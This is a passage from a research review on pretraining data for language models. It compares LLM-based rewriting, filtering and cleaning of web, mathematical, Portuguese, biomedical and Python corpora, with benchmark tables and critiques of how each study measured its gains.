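The raw text mixed in with rewrites has to be reasonably good, though. When Huang and colleagues filled half the training set with randomly chosen raw text, REWIRE's rewrites did about as well as raw text alone, or worse. The mixture did better than raw text alone when they used the DCLM classifier to choose the best rewrites and the best raw text, but some of that gain must come from the selection. Their own system, DataOrchestra, uses a small model to decide whether to drop, keep, clean or rewrite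 each passage. It either drops or keeps unchanged about 35% of passages. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on its output averaged 47.7, compared with 45.7 for ProX, and DataOrchestra needed no added raw text because it had already left the good passages alone.

The best share of rewritten text depends on how researchers measure success. Niklaus and colleagues varied the share from 10% to 90%. Averaged over their four formats, the benchmark score rose from 15.1 at 10% to about 16.8 between 60% and 80%, and was still 16.7 at 90%. Roberts and colleagues used the same four kinds of rewrite but measured how well models predict varied human-written text. In their largest experiment, the best of the four shares they tried was 32%. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) studied WRAP-style rewrites of unfiltered web pages. According to Roberts and colleagues, it also put the best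 share near 30% and found that rewrites alone did worse than the original text.

### How large does the rewriting model need to be?

Nguyen and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model because REWIRE relies on the model's knowledge and reasoning as well as its ability to rephrase. They didn't test a smaller one. Niklaus and colleagues treat this as a claim that good rewriting requires a large model, and they dispute it. They used Gemma 3 models of five sizes to write mathematics problems, and then trained models of several sizes on the results:

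| Trained model | 0.27B rewriter | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion parameters | 13.80 | 15.31 | 15.06 | 14.68 | 14.76 |
| 2.9 billion | 13.80 | 15.97 | 14.75 | 16.40 | 15.72 |
| 6.2 billion | 14.39 | 16.85 | 16.69 | 17.06 | 16.69 |

The smallest rewriter was clearly too weak, but making the rewriter larger than 1 billion parameters brought no consistent gain. REWIRE's more complicated prompt needed a somewhat larger model. Its score rose from 13.7 with the 1-billion-parameter rewriter to 14.6 with the 4-billion one, then fell slightly at 12 and 27 billion.

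Rewriter size affects individual benchmarks differently, even though the averages are flat. For the 1.2-billion-parameter model, scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose with every increase in rewriter size, from 10.6 to 14.3. Scores on SQuAD, the reading test, peaked at 53.8 with the 1-billion-parameter rewriter and fell to 42.1 with the largest. The average of the 11 benchmarks other than SQuAD was 11.1 with the 1-billion-parameter rewriter and 11.3 with the 27-billion one. A small rewriter is good enough for a general mixture, but a team that cares most about mathematics may still want a bigger one.

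Earlier work also found that moderate sizes were enough. Roberts and colleagues report that a 1.8-billion-parameter rewriter kept most of the gain WRAP got from a 7-billion one, and that BeyondWeb's gains levelled off near 3 billion. There is less evidence against REWIRE's use of a 70-billion-parameter rewriter to rescue bad pages. Niklaus and colleagues compared 1-billion and 12-billion rewriters on low-quality pages with four prompts, and the larger one did better only with the tutorial prompt. They didn't test REWIRE's own prompt or any model as large as 70 billion. Rescuing pages seems unlikely to need such a large model, but these tests don't rule it out.

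Model family mattered more than model size. Rewrites by SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, averaged 16.55 across the four new formats, while those by five other models of similar size averaged between 14.49 and 15.54. Niklaus and colleagues therefore used SmolLM2 to build FinePhrase, a public dataset of 486 billion rewritten tokens. When mixed with FineWeb-HQ, its table format scored 17.18, which is 3.4 points above DCLM.

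SmolLM2 was also bad at following the instructions. In a sample of 1,000 mathematics outputs, only 68% of SmolLM2's contained a complete solution, compared with 100% of Qwen 3's. Niklaus and colleagues think SmolLM2's rewrites worked better because they were more varied. In a sample of 10,000 outputs per model, 7,619 of Qwen 3's began with the same ten characters. Qwen 3 produced only 40 distinct openings, while SmolLM2 produced 1,897. They call this repetition "template collapse".

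The other models fit this explanation poorly. Gemma 3 produced 1,857 distinct openings, nearly as many as SmolLM2, but scored 14.72. Falcon 3 produced only 476 and came second with 15.54. Texts that share an opening such as "Problem:" may also differ in everything that follows, since the opening is only a heading. Niklaus and colleagues also suggest that SmolLM2's own training included rewriting tasks, which may have made it better at rewriting in ways that a count of openings doesn't capture.

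### Invented facts and lost details

Rewriting can introduce false statements. Niklaus and colleagues show several rewrites of an article about Paul Revere Williams, a Los Angeles architect who died in 1980. One rewrite, a table, lists Ellen DeGeneres as one of his "notable clients", although she was in her early twenties when he died. The article probably named her as a later owner of one of his houses, and the table lost that distinction by putting all the names in one column. The mathematics prompt produced a question about who Williams was, with no calculation.

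REWIRE's prompt can produce text that has almost nothing to do with the original page. In one example from Nguyen and colleagues, a spam page of random words containing the phrase "insert excel into onenote" became a tidy guide with three methods for putting a spreadsheet into a note-taking program. The instructions came from Llama, the rewriting model, so training on this text is closer to learning from Llama than to learning from a cleaned-up web page.

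Errors are common in mathematics too. Only 57% of the equations in SmolLM2's mathematics problems were correct, compared with 79% of Qwen 3's, yet models trained on SmolLM2's rewrites scored better on average. This suggests that a model can learn useful things about language and problem-solving from flawed examples. The errors may still do harm that few of the benchmarks would detect.

Nguyen and colleagues checked directly for harm and found that adding rewrites raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, from 23.4% to 26.6%. Its average on a group of knowledge tests rose from 51.3 to 54.3. Rewriting evidently didn't make the model worse at widely known facts. But the most likely kind of damage is an invented detail about an obscure subject, such as a little-known architect, and that would almost never affect these scores.

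Rewrites also leave out some of the original text. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports that Wikipedia-style rewrites averaged 708 tokens, against 1,243 for the DCLM originals. A 1,024-token output limit accounts for some of the cut, and some of the missing text was presumably clutter.

Newer methods train the rewriter to stay close to its source. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes one that rewards the rewriter for good writing, for faithfulness to the original page, and for covering what the trained model has yet to learn. Faithfulness may make the text less useful for training. Huang and colleagues had a large model check rewrites of 700,000 documents, and found that REWIRE's rewrites lost information and added errors more often than those of RePro, a rewriter trained to be faithful. But in their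 tests without a mix-in, RePro's 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.3, compared with 45.0 for REWIRE and 44.8 for raw text. REWIRE's lead over RePro was largest on the science tests, at 7.0 points on SciQ and nearly 5 on ARC, which suggests that REWIRE's text is useful partly because the rewriter adds knowledge.

### Better text, or text that looks like the tests?

Several of the winning formats consist of questions and answers, and so do most benchmarks. SQuAD had a particularly large effect on the results of Niklaus and colleagues. This table separates it from a simple average of the other 11 benchmarks:

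| Training text | SQuAD | Other 11 |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-HQ, no rewriting | 34.5 | 9.1 |
| DCLM, no rewriting | 42.6 | 10.6 |
| Question-answer pairs | 51.7 | 10.6 |
| FAQ | 50.2 | 10.6 |
| Tutorial | 45.5 | 10.9 |
| Mathematics | 53.8 | 11.1 |
| Table | 47.4 | 11.2 |
| SmolLM2, average of the four new formats | 59.7 | 12.0 |

Without SQuAD, question-answer pairs and FAQs only tie with DCLM, so almost all of their advantage comes from that one reading test. Mathematics problems and tables keep a small lead over DCLM, and SmolLM2's rewrites keep a larger one. Every format stays well ahead of unrewritten FineWeb-HQ. Format explains much of the advantage over DCLM, but it can't easily explain all of the improvement over FineWeb-HQ.

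Nguyen and colleagues found a similar effect with Nemotron-CC's question-answer pairs. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the pairs raised accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, from 25% to 38%, but raised the average over 22 tasks by only 0.1 points. Answering multiple-choice questions is a real skill, but developers can teach it later with far less text.

Leaked test questions are a less likely explanation. Niklaus and colleagues searched for ten-word sequences shared with the benchmarks and found matches in 735 rewritten documents per billion tokens, versus 841 in the source. But DCLM had only 365, and the search would miss test questions that the rewriter had paraphrased.

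Roberts and colleagues avoided the problem of test formats by measuring how well a model predicts ordinary text. Their validation loss, bits per byte, is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte. They trained 22-billion-parameter models on FineWeb-Edu with different shares of FinePhrase rewrites. Replacing 32% of the text with rewrites lowered the average loss over 16 text collections from 1.061 to 0.983, with improvements on 14 of them. The gain was small on Wikipedia (0.726 to 0.716) and much larger on computer code (1.106 to 0.694), which contributed a third of the average improvement. SmolLM2, the rewriter, had trained on a lot of code, while FineWeb-Edu contains little, so much of the benefit probably came from knowledge SmolLM2 already had.

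To limit that transfer of knowledge, the team also trained rewriters on the same 5 billion tokens they would rewrite. Each rewriter was the same size as the model that would learn from it, and received no outside data except 1,000 example rewrites from a stronger model. At every size from 0.55 to 3 billion parameters, a mixture of original text and rewrites predicted text better than the best run on the original text alone. Rewriting can therefore help even when the rewriter adds almost no outside knowledge. The benefit appeared mainly when training had to repeat the original text many times. On a set of question-answering benchmarks, the 3-billion-parameter model did better without rewrites until its compute budget exceeded six passes through the original text.

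## Does filtering or cleaning improve continued pretraining?

In most published tests, continued pretraining works better on filtered or cleaned text than on the same corpus in raw form. The largest gains are about 3 to 6 points on benchmarks from the same field or language, and on one corpus of medical papers filtering made no difference. Results from training from scratch don't settle this question, because an already trained model has abilities that training on narrow text can damage, and a specialised corpus is often so small that training has to repeat the filtered text.

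### Mathematical web text

Zhou and colleagues ran the most detailed test, using ProX, their program-based cleaning system, on OpenWebMath. They continued pretraining TinyLlama for about 15 billion tokens and three 7-billion-parameter models for about 10 billion: Llama-2, CodeLlama (a version of Llama-2 specialised in code) and Mistral. The scores are averages over nine mathematics benchmarks, ranging from primary-school word problems to competition questions.

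| Model | Base model | Plain continued pretraining | ProX | Gain over base | Gain over plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | 14.7 | 21.5 | 25.7 | 11.0 | 4.2 |
| Llama-2 | 31.5 | 42.8 | 46.1 | 14.6 | 3.3 |
| CodeLlama | 29.1 | 43.2 | 49.4 | 20.3 | 6.2 |
| Mistral | 51.6 | 54.8 | 59.2 | 7.6 | 4.4 |

The paper emphasizes gains over the base model, but even the gains over continued pretraining on the raw text are large for a change that mostly removes text. For Mistral, cleaning more than doubled the gain from continued pretraining.

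Zhou and colleagues also compare their CodeLlama result with Llemma, a mathematics model that started from CodeLlama and trained on 200 billion tokens. Llemma scored 50.9, only 1.5 points more than the ProX model, which trained on a twentieth as many tokens. But continued pretraining on 10 billion tokens without cleaning produced about two-thirds of Llemma's gain, so cleaning explains only part of why the ProX model came close with fewer tokens.

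ProX cut the corpus from 15 billion tokens to 4.7 billion. The 7-billion-parameter models trained on the cleaned text for about 2.2 passes, while the plain runs stopped after 70% of the raw text. Chai and Xiong found that a second pass over the same text helps nearly as much as fresh text, so repetition probably did the ProX models little harm. A much longer run could turn out differently, because at 50 billion tokens the plain run would be on its fourth pass and the ProX run on its eleventh.

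The hand-written rules that made TinyLlama's results worse kept 6.5 billion tokens, more than ProX did, so a shortage of text can't explain the low score of 18.4. Rules designed for ordinary prose may misjudge pages full of symbols and short lines, although Zhou and colleagues didn't test this. Processing designed for mathematical text can help. *MathPile* (2023) reports that Mistral became worse at mathematics when trained on Wikipedia text that hadn't been through the project's processing pipeline, even when there was more of it.

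### How much depends on one small test?

Zhou and colleagues trained each model once on each version of the text, and one of their nine benchmarks, a set of university-entrance questions called SAT Math, is very noisy. Its scores move in steps of 3.1 points, which means it has only 32 questions, and one more correct answer raises the nine-benchmark average by 0.35 points. At the last three checkpoints of one CodeLlama run, the SAT Math score went from 56.2 to 71.9 to 50.0, and the average went from 48.2 to 51.0 and back to 48.2.

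These are the averages of the other eight benchmarks, with the two stages of ProX shown separately:

| Model | Plain | Whole documents removed | Line edits added |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | 21.1 | 24.8 | 25.0 |
| Llama-2 | 42.7 | 45.3 | 45.2 |
| CodeLlama | 43.1 | 48.0 | 47.8 |
| Mistral | 53.4 | 56.0 | 57.2 |

Training on text refined with the full version of ProX still beats training on the raw text by about 2.5 to 4.7 points. The overall result is unlikely to be luck, because all four models improved and, for the three whose checkpoint scores are easiest to compare, the lead was about as large over the last three checkpoints as at the end.

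The case for line edits is much weaker. Adding them to document filtering raised every model's average across all nine benchmarks by 0.6 to 2.8 points, which Zhou and colleagues describe as a consistent improvement. But most of the gain comes from two to four more correct answers on SAT Math. On the other eight benchmarks, line edits made almost no difference for three of the four models. In the earlier tests on general web text, line edits removed a similar share of the remaining tokens and added 1.1 points. For mathematical text, a team could probably get most of the benefit by only dropping bad documents.

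### Selecting from the same corpus with a large judge

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Data Selection with Language Models for Mathematical Texts*, tested document selection alone on OpenWebMath. They used Qwen-72B to judge every document directly, without a smaller rater model. They asked it whether the text shows "mathematical intelligence" and whether it is suitable for learning mathematics. As in Ask-LLM, the score for each question is the model's probability of answering "yes", but here only "yes" and "no" count as possible answers. The document's final score is the product of the two. A page about adding matrices got 0.991 and 0.954, for a final score of about 0.95, while a Wikipedia editor's warning to a user got nearly zero. OpenWebMath's own classifier had given that warning 0.61, so the already filtered corpus still contained pages with no mathematics.

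Zhang and colleagues kept documents scoring at least 0.6 and trained three models on about 2.5 billion tokens each. For comparison, they trained the same models on an equal amount of randomly chosen OpenWebMath text. Each cell gives the scores for the base model, random text and selected text, in that order:

| Model | MATH (competition problems) | GSM8K (school problems) | BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) |
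|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 11.0 / 10.2 / 11.0 | 17.3 / 18.9 / 18.9 | 34.2 / 36.3 / 34.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.9 / 5.1 / 7.7 | 12.5 / 19.8 / 22.0 | 39.9 / 41.5 / 42.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 12.9 / 14.3 / 16.1 | 38.8 / 44.1 / 45.4 | 55.9 / 56.5 / 58.6 |

Selection helped both larger models on every test, by 1.2 to 2.6 points, but had no clear effect on Gemma-2B. These gains are smaller than ProX's, but that doesn't show that ProX selects better text, because the training here was only a quarter as long and the benchmarks were different.

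The paper also reports that text chosen by two other methods, QuRating and DSIR, did worse than random OpenWebMath text in all nine comparisons. This is weak evidence about the methods in general. QuRating's text came from a general collection, not from OpenWebMath, so that comparison mostly shows that mathematical text is better for learning mathematics. DSIR selects text that resembles a target set, which here was Wikipedia.

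Developers usually fine-tune a model after continued pretraining, and this can reduce the benefit of better text. In a smaller experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral on 329 million tokens for three epochs. The base model scored 12.9 on MATH, compared with 13.7 after training on selected text and 10.5 after training on random text. After fine-tuning on worked mathematics problems, the two trained models scored 28.1 and 27.0, so the gap between them shrank by about two-thirds. Fine-tuning without continued pretraining gave 27.2.

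Results from code, mathematics and logic also offer some support. *CritiQ* (2025) continued pretraining a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on texts from these fields and found that sampling by quality score gave better results on related tasks than sampling uniformly.

### Less text against more training

The mathematical tests gave both runs the same number of training tokens. *Curió-Edu 7B* (Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini, 2025) also compares filtered text with unfiltered text given five times as much training. The team adapted Llama-2, whose original training text was only about 0.05% Portuguese, using ClassiCC-PT, the Portuguese web corpus that Almeida later rewrote. They used a classifier to select pages that scored highly for educational or scientific content, which left about 10 billion tokens, and trained on this selection twice.

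The scores come from PoETa V2, a collection of more than 40 Portuguese tasks, on a scale where random guessing gives about zero:

| Training text | Unique tokens | Training tokens | 7 billion parameters | 1.1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | – | 29.2 | 10.1 |
| Unfiltered sample | 20 billion | 20 billion | 32.9 | 13.0 |
| Unfiltered | 100 billion | 100 billion | 34.6 | 14.4 |
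| Educational selection | 10 billion | 20 billion | 37.6 | 13.7 |

With equal training, selection raised the larger model's score by 4.7 points. Selection also beat training on 100 billion unfiltered tokens by 3 points. This is unusually strong evidence for filtering, because the unfiltered run used more compute and ten times as many unique tokens. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) similarly found that, when training German models from scratch, several passes over a small filtered set beat a single pass over a larger, less filtered one.

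The exact size of the Portuguese gain is uncertain. The paper's text gives the selected 7-billion-parameter model a score of 36.3, while its table gives 37.6. The score for 20 billion unfiltered tokens may also come from partway through the longer run, because the paper describes no separate run of that length. If so, the learning rate had not yet fallen to its final value, which would probably have lowered the score. Neither problem changes the main result, since even 36.3 is 1.7 points above the score of the full unfiltered run, 34.6.

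Some of the gain comes from the filter favoring educational pages, which suit exams and tests of general knowledge. Compared with the 100-billion-token model, the selected model gained 8.9 points on general knowledge and 7.8 on exams, but only 0.2 on common sense and almost nothing on text understanding. It didn't do worse in any category, so favoring educational pages did no visible harm in Portuguese.

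The smaller model did not beat the full unfiltered run. It scored 13.7 against 14.4 in the paper's table, or 14.1 against 14.6 in the paper's text, though it needed only a fifth of the training. Almeida and colleagues suggest that small models lack the capacity to benefit from selected text and need more variety. That may be true, but TinyLlama, which also has 1.1 billion parameters, gained 4.2 points from ProX. The Portuguese tests may instead have been too hard. The small model was guessing on the exams, where it scored below zero with all three kinds of training text, so those scores can't show whether the text was any good.

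Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea (2025), in *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering*, ran a more closely matched test, also with Llama-2-7B. Gemma 3 scored more than a million Romanian web pages for educational value, and the researchers trained a small model to predict those scores. They kept pages that scored at least 3.5 and cut each to at most 4,096 tokens, leaving 6.43 billion tokens. They trained one copy of the model on this text and another on an equal amount of unfiltered text. Because the filtered pages were longer, they matched the amounts without counting padding, the filler that brings short documents up to a fixed length.

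Training on the filtered text led to higher scores than training on the unfiltered text on Romanian translations of MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag. Training on a similar amount of text selected by JQL, an existing multilingual rater, also raised scores, but by less. The gain on HellaSwag contrasts with several English experiments, in which educational filtering lowered scores on that common-sense test. Negoiță and colleagues present the results in a chart without exact figures and ran each configuration once, so it is hard to judge how much the smaller differences mean.

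The Romanian test shows that the filtered text was better token for token, but not whether a team should discard the rest. Even with a much looser cut-off of 2, the corpus held 31.6 billion tokens, about five times as many as the selected set, and nobody trained a model on all of them. The Portuguese experiment suggests that the filtered text could still give better results, at least for a model of this size.

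A developer who has already trained on unfiltered text doesn't need to start again to benefit from filtering. *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025) pretrained a model on unfiltered web text and then continued on filtered text. This improved the model about as much as using filtered text from the start. The choice of filter still matters, because in the study's German experiments, which trained models from scratch, a classifier based on the DCLM approach helped, but one based on FineWeb-Edu's labels only matched the unfiltered text.

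### When a corpus is already good

The clearest null result comes from *Biomed-Enriched* (Touchent, Godey and de la Clergerie, 2025). The team split about 4.5 million open-access biomedical papers into 133 million paragraphs. Llama-3.1-70B marked 400,000 of these for educational quality and type, and a small model learned to label the rest. The team then continued pretraining OLMo2-7B, an open model, on different versions of the corpus, using 33.6 billion tokens and the same settings for each run.

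| Training text | Average of nine medical tests |
|---|---|
| Base model | 59.1 |
| Whole corpus | 60.4 |
| Paragraphs with a quality score of at least 3 | 60.3 |
| Clinical articles repeated ten times | 58.7 |
| Filtering, repetition and added labels combined | 61.1 |

Filtering alone raised scores on some tests and lowered them on others, leaving the average unchanged. Training on the combined recipe scored 0.7 points higher than training on the whole corpus, but the recipe also repeated clinical and French articles and added a label to each paragraph, so the gain isn't evidence for filtering. The 5% improvement highlighted in the abstract, on MMLU's professional medicine test, came from repeating clinical articles. It amounts to 4 percentage points, or 11 of the test's 272 questions, and the same repetition lowered the overall average below the base model's.

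Filtering probably did little because the corpus had few bad paragraphs. The median paragraph scored 4 out of 5, above the cut-off of 3. OpenWebMath had also been through a classifier, but ProX still removed about two-thirds of it. Before filtering a whole corpus, a team can score a sample to see how much of it looks worthless. It should also separately test any repetition of favoured material, which the clinical results show can do harm.

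### Does filtered text make a model forget more?

A model can lose existing abilities when it trains on text from one field, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedy is replay, which mixes general text back into the training set. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) notes that earlier work found more forgetting as models grew from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters, at least during fine-tuning. It also describes recent evidence that replay can improve results in the new field as well as protect old abilities.

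Filtering could increase or reduce forgetting. Filtered text covers fewer subjects and repeats more often, which might pull the model further from its original abilities. But if the model needs less training on better text to reach the same result, it has less time to drift. Most of the experiments above can't show which effect is stronger, because Zhou and colleagues tested only mathematics, Touchent and colleagues only medicine, and the Portuguese and Romanian teams only their own languages. The Portuguese model could have lost much of its English without affecting any reported score.

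Mistral showed signs of forgetting even on ProX's mathematics tests. Its average fell from 51.6 to 46.5 after the first billion tokens of raw text, then recovered. Its score on word problems involving tables fell from 52.9 to 46.6 over the whole run on raw text, and to 49.8 with ProX's cleaned text. The drop was smaller with cleaned text, but this is only one benchmark and one model.

Zhang and colleagues provide a better comparison because they tested all their models on seven benchmarks of knowledge, reading and reasoning. Their published averages also include the three tests that improved with mathematical training. These are the averages for the seven alone:

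| Model | Base model | Random OpenWebMath text | Selected text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 52.4 | 52.0 | 52.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 56.4 | 57.1 | 56.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.2 | 62.0 | 61.7 |

Training on either kind of text caused little forgetting, and selection made no consistent difference. But Mistral's learning rate was a twentieth of the starting rate Zhou and colleagues used, and its run was a quarter as long. The result therefore can't rule out a difference after heavier training, where forgetting is a more serious risk.

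Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) measured forgetting in more detail in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*. They continued pretraining six models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on FineWeb-Edu pages crawled after the cutoff date of each model's original training text. Every model's average score across 13 general benchmarks stayed within 1 percentage point of its starting value.

Average accuracy can stay steady even when many individual answers change. On true-or-false questions about events before the cut-off date, OLMo2-7B went from wrong to right on 26.0% of questions and from right to wrong on 9.3%. Llama-3.1-8B gained 8.2% and lost 8.5%, so its accuracy barely changed although about one answer in six did. Not all of these losses are forgotten facts, because a model that guesses at a true-or-false question can easily change its answer.

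This study suggests that strict filtering does little harm, since 6 billion tokens with a FineWeb-Edu score of at least 4 worked about as well as 40 billion with a score of at least 3.5. But both sets were heavily filtered, and the study included no run on unfiltered pages for comparison. The new text also contained a lot of built-in replay, because 60 to 70% of the web addresses had appeared in earlier crawls. A medical or mathematical corpus would overlap much less with a model's original training text.

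Unusually, Öncel and colleagues repeated some of their training. Retraining two models changed their scores on recent events by 0.012 and 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with an average gain of 0.043 across the six models. They also found that the best learning rate for acquiring new facts was roughly ten times or one tenth the best rate for general ability. The result of comparing forgetting on two corpora could therefore depend on the learning rate, so researchers would need to test several rates.

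### Choosing text to limit forgetting

Instead of filtering for quality and hoping that old abilities survive, a developer can select text by its likely effect on the model. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, do this for medical text using Fisher information, a measure of how strongly a model's predictions depend on each parameter. They estimate it for parameter i by running the model on M general documents and averaging the squared gradient:

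Λᵢ = (1/M) × Σ (∂loss/∂θᵢ)²

The gradient describes how the loss changes with each parameter. A large Λᵢ means that small changes to parameter i strongly affect predictions for general text, so the parameter probably matters to existing abilities. When the team selected training text without this information, Fisher values fell mainly in the parameters where they had been highest, which the team treats as a sign of forgetting.

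For each medical document, the method computes the gradient g and makes two versions of it. Multiplying each component by √Λᵢ emphasises the parameters that matter most to general text, and dividing by √Λᵢ emphasises those that are freer to change. The algorithm then looks for a set of documents with a high value of

log det(I + βΣaaᵀ) + α log det(I + γΣffᵀ)

where a and f are the two versions of each document's gradient, I is the identity matrix, and α, β and γ set the balance. The determinant, "det", grows when the gradients are large and point in different directions. With β = 1, two documents whose gradients have length 1 and are at right angles give a determinant of 4 in the first term, while two with identical gradients give only 3. The method therefore avoids choosing many documents that would teach the model the same thing.

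TinyLlama did better on medical tasks and kept more of its general abilities after training on 1 billion selected tokens than after training on 10 billion tokens with replay. Selection would therefore greatly reduce the compute needed for training, though computing a gradient for every candidate document also takes compute.

The explanation for this success is less convincing than the result. Both terms in the formula increase with gradient size, so the method doesn't penalise documents that strongly affect the important parameters, and may even favour them. These documents may share language and knowledge with general text, and so act as a kind of replay within the medical corpus. If so, a strict filter that keeps only the most specialised pages could remove the text that helps a model retain its general knowledge.

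## Does rewriting improve continued pretraining?

Rewriting has produced much larger gains in continued pretraining than filtering or cleaning, but the results vary widely. It raised one model's score on a Python programming test by 14.5 points, another model's score on Portuguese tasks by about 3, and a third model's score on tests in Chichewa, a language of Malawi, by less than 1. In all three experiments, the model that rewrote the text was stronger than the model trained on it, so part of the gain may come from knowledge passed from the stronger model to the weaker one.

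### Good and poor Portuguese text

Almeida tested whether rewriting helps good and poor text equally. Each page in the Portuguese web corpus ClassiCC-PT has two scores from 0 to 5, one for educational content and one for science and technology. Almeida used two subsets of 10 billion tokens each, one of pages that scored above 2.5 on either scale and one of pages that scored between 0.5 and 2. The 7-billion-parameter model Qwen-2.5 rewrote every page in four styles: simple language, encyclopedic prose, technical language, and questions and answers.

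The rewrites of each subset came to about 30 billion tokens, so the average rewrite was three-quarters as long as its source. With the originals added, each training set held about 40 billion tokens. For comparison, Almeida trained the same models on the originals alone, repeated to fill the same budget. The models were TinyLlama and the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, and the test was again the 44 tasks of PoETa V2, where guessing scores 0. The table gives each run's best score, with the billions of training tokens it took in brackets:

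| Training text | 7 billion parameters | 1.1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| High-rated, with rewrites | 41.0 (30) | 15.1 (25) |
| High-rated, originals only | 38.5 (20) | 13.7 (30) |
| Low-rated, with rewrites | 35.8 (20) | 13.8 (30) |
| Low-rated, originals only | 35.2 (20) | 15.1 (20) |

Rewriting high-rated text raised the larger model's score by 3.4 points after 30 billion training tokens, compared with training on the originals alone. The originals-only run had peaked earlier, and the gain over that peak is 2.5 points. Rewriting low-rated text added only about 0.5 points, which could easily be chance, because Almeida ran each configuration once and the run on high-rated originals lost 0.8 points between its peak and 30 billion tokens. The gain on high-rated text is probably real, but it is much smaller than the gain from training on good Portuguese text in the first place, since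 Llama-2 started from 29.2 on this benchmark in the Curió-Edu experiment.

The smaller model shows no such pattern. Rewriting raised its best score on high-rated text by 1.4 points and lowered it on low-rated text by 1.3, so unmodified low-rated text did as well as rewritten high-rated text. Almeida suggests that a small model may lack the capacity to use the rewrites, or may learn more from the variety of ordinary web pages. But the benchmark may be too hard for this model to show a difference between the four runs, since their best scores lie within 1.5 points of each other and not far above guessing, and the runs overtook one another several times during training.

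### More text or better text?

The runs with rewrites had four times as many unique tokens as the runs without. After 30 billion training tokens, a run with rewrites had not repeated any text, while a run on originals alone was finishing its third pass through the same pages. On high-rated text, the score at that point was still rising with rewrites but falling without them. Some of the 3.4-point gain may therefore come from having more unique text, regardless of its source.

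Almeida replies that if the number of unique tokens were the main cause, both subsets should have gained about equally. This rules out the simplest form of the objection, that all extra text helps equally. But extra text helps only if the model can still learn from it, and the low-rated runs levelled off after 15 to 20 billion tokens even with rewrites. Thirty billion more tokens could add several points if the text is good and almost nothing if it is poor. The results would then look the same whether rewriting improved the text or just supplied more of it.

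Training on 40 billion tokens of unmodified text would show whether rewriting works through volume or through wording. This should be possible for low-rated text, because ClassiCC-PT contains about 120 billion tokens. It is harder for high-rated text, since the Curió-Edu team found only about 10 billion tokens of it in the same corpus. A Portuguese developer who has used all the high-rated text can't easily collect more, so the distinction hardly matters to them.

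Rewriting might still make poor pages useful. The gain on low-rated text was small, but those rewrites were mixed only with low-rated originals. When Niklaus and colleagues trained models from scratch, rewrites of poor pages likewise added little when mixed with poor originals, but far more when mixed with good ones. None of the Portuguese runs used that second mixture, which a team short of good pages would most want to use.

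### What the Portuguese model learned and lost

The 7-billion-parameter model's score on general-knowledge tasks fell from 48.2 with high-rated originals to 44.8 with rewrites, which suggests that the gain did not come mainly from facts that Qwen added. Almeida suggests that rewriting sometimes distorts facts. Repetition may also matter, because by 30 billion tokens the model trained on originals had been trained on each page about three times in its exact wording. The other model had been trained on most originals only once, and the rest of its training text was shorter versions that probably left out details.

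Exam scores are also evidence against the idea that the rewriting model supplied the missing knowledge. Both training sets included Qwen's rewrites, but the model trained on high-rated text scored 34.1 on exams, while the one trained on low-rated text scored 21.3.

On ethics tasks, by contrast, rewriting raised the score by 5.1 points for high-rated text and 5.7 for low-rated text, so the source's rating hardly mattered. This gain plausibly did come from Qwen. An instruction-tuned model, one trained to answer requests helpfully, has learned which answers to ethical questions people approve of, and that could influence almost anything it writes.

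### Rewriting Python code

The largest gains come from computer code. Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025) built SwallowCode, a corpus of 16.1 billion tokens of Python, by filtering and rewriting public code from The Stack v2, as described in *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*. They used ordinary software for the filtering. They first dropped files that Python could not compile, which cut about 41 million files to 37 million. They then dropped files that scored poorly on a linter, a program that checks code against style rules, which left 24 million.

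Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct then rewrote each file twice. Suppose a file contains this function, which removes repeated items from a list:

```
def f(l):
    r = []
    for i in l:
        if i not in r: r.append(i)
    return r
```

The first rewrite follows Google's style guide for Python. It gives functions and variables clear names, states what type of data they hold and adds a docstring, a short description of what the function does:

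```
def remove_duplicates(items: list[int]) -> list[int]:
    """Return the items in order, without repeats."""
    unique_items = []
    for item in items:
        if item not in unique_items:
            unique_items.append(item)
    return unique_items
```

The second rewrite changes what the code does and how. It makes each file work without outside code, replaces slow methods with faster ones, and turns trivial files into more instructive examples. Here it might replace the loop with a single line:

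```
def remove_duplicates(items: list[int]) -> list[int]:
    """Return the items in order, without repeats."""
    return list(dict.fromkeys(items))
```

The original code searches a growing list for every item, so doubling the input roughly quadruples the work when most items differ, while in the new version the work only doubles. The source file didn't contain the faster method, so a model that learns it has learned it from the 70-billion-parameter model. Fujii and colleagues tried putting both sets of instructions in one prompt, but the model followed only some of them.

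They tested the corpus by continuing to pretrain Llama-3.1-8B on 50 billion tokens, of which only 8 billion (16%) were Python. The rest was mostly Japanese and English text and stayed the same in every run. No run used a code file more than once, so these results avoid the repetition problem in the Portuguese study. The main benchmark was HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. HumanEval+ uses the same problems but checks each answer with many more tests.

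| Python text | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| Stack-Edu | 37.0 | 32.0 |
| The Stack v2, unfiltered | 36.9 | 31.4 |
| Files that don't compile removed | 37.9 | 31.1 |
| Files with poor linter marks also removed | 39.5 | 33.2 |
| Files the 70B model marked below 6 out of 10 also removed | 39.5 | 34.0 |
| Linted files after the first rewrite | 48.6 | 41.1 |
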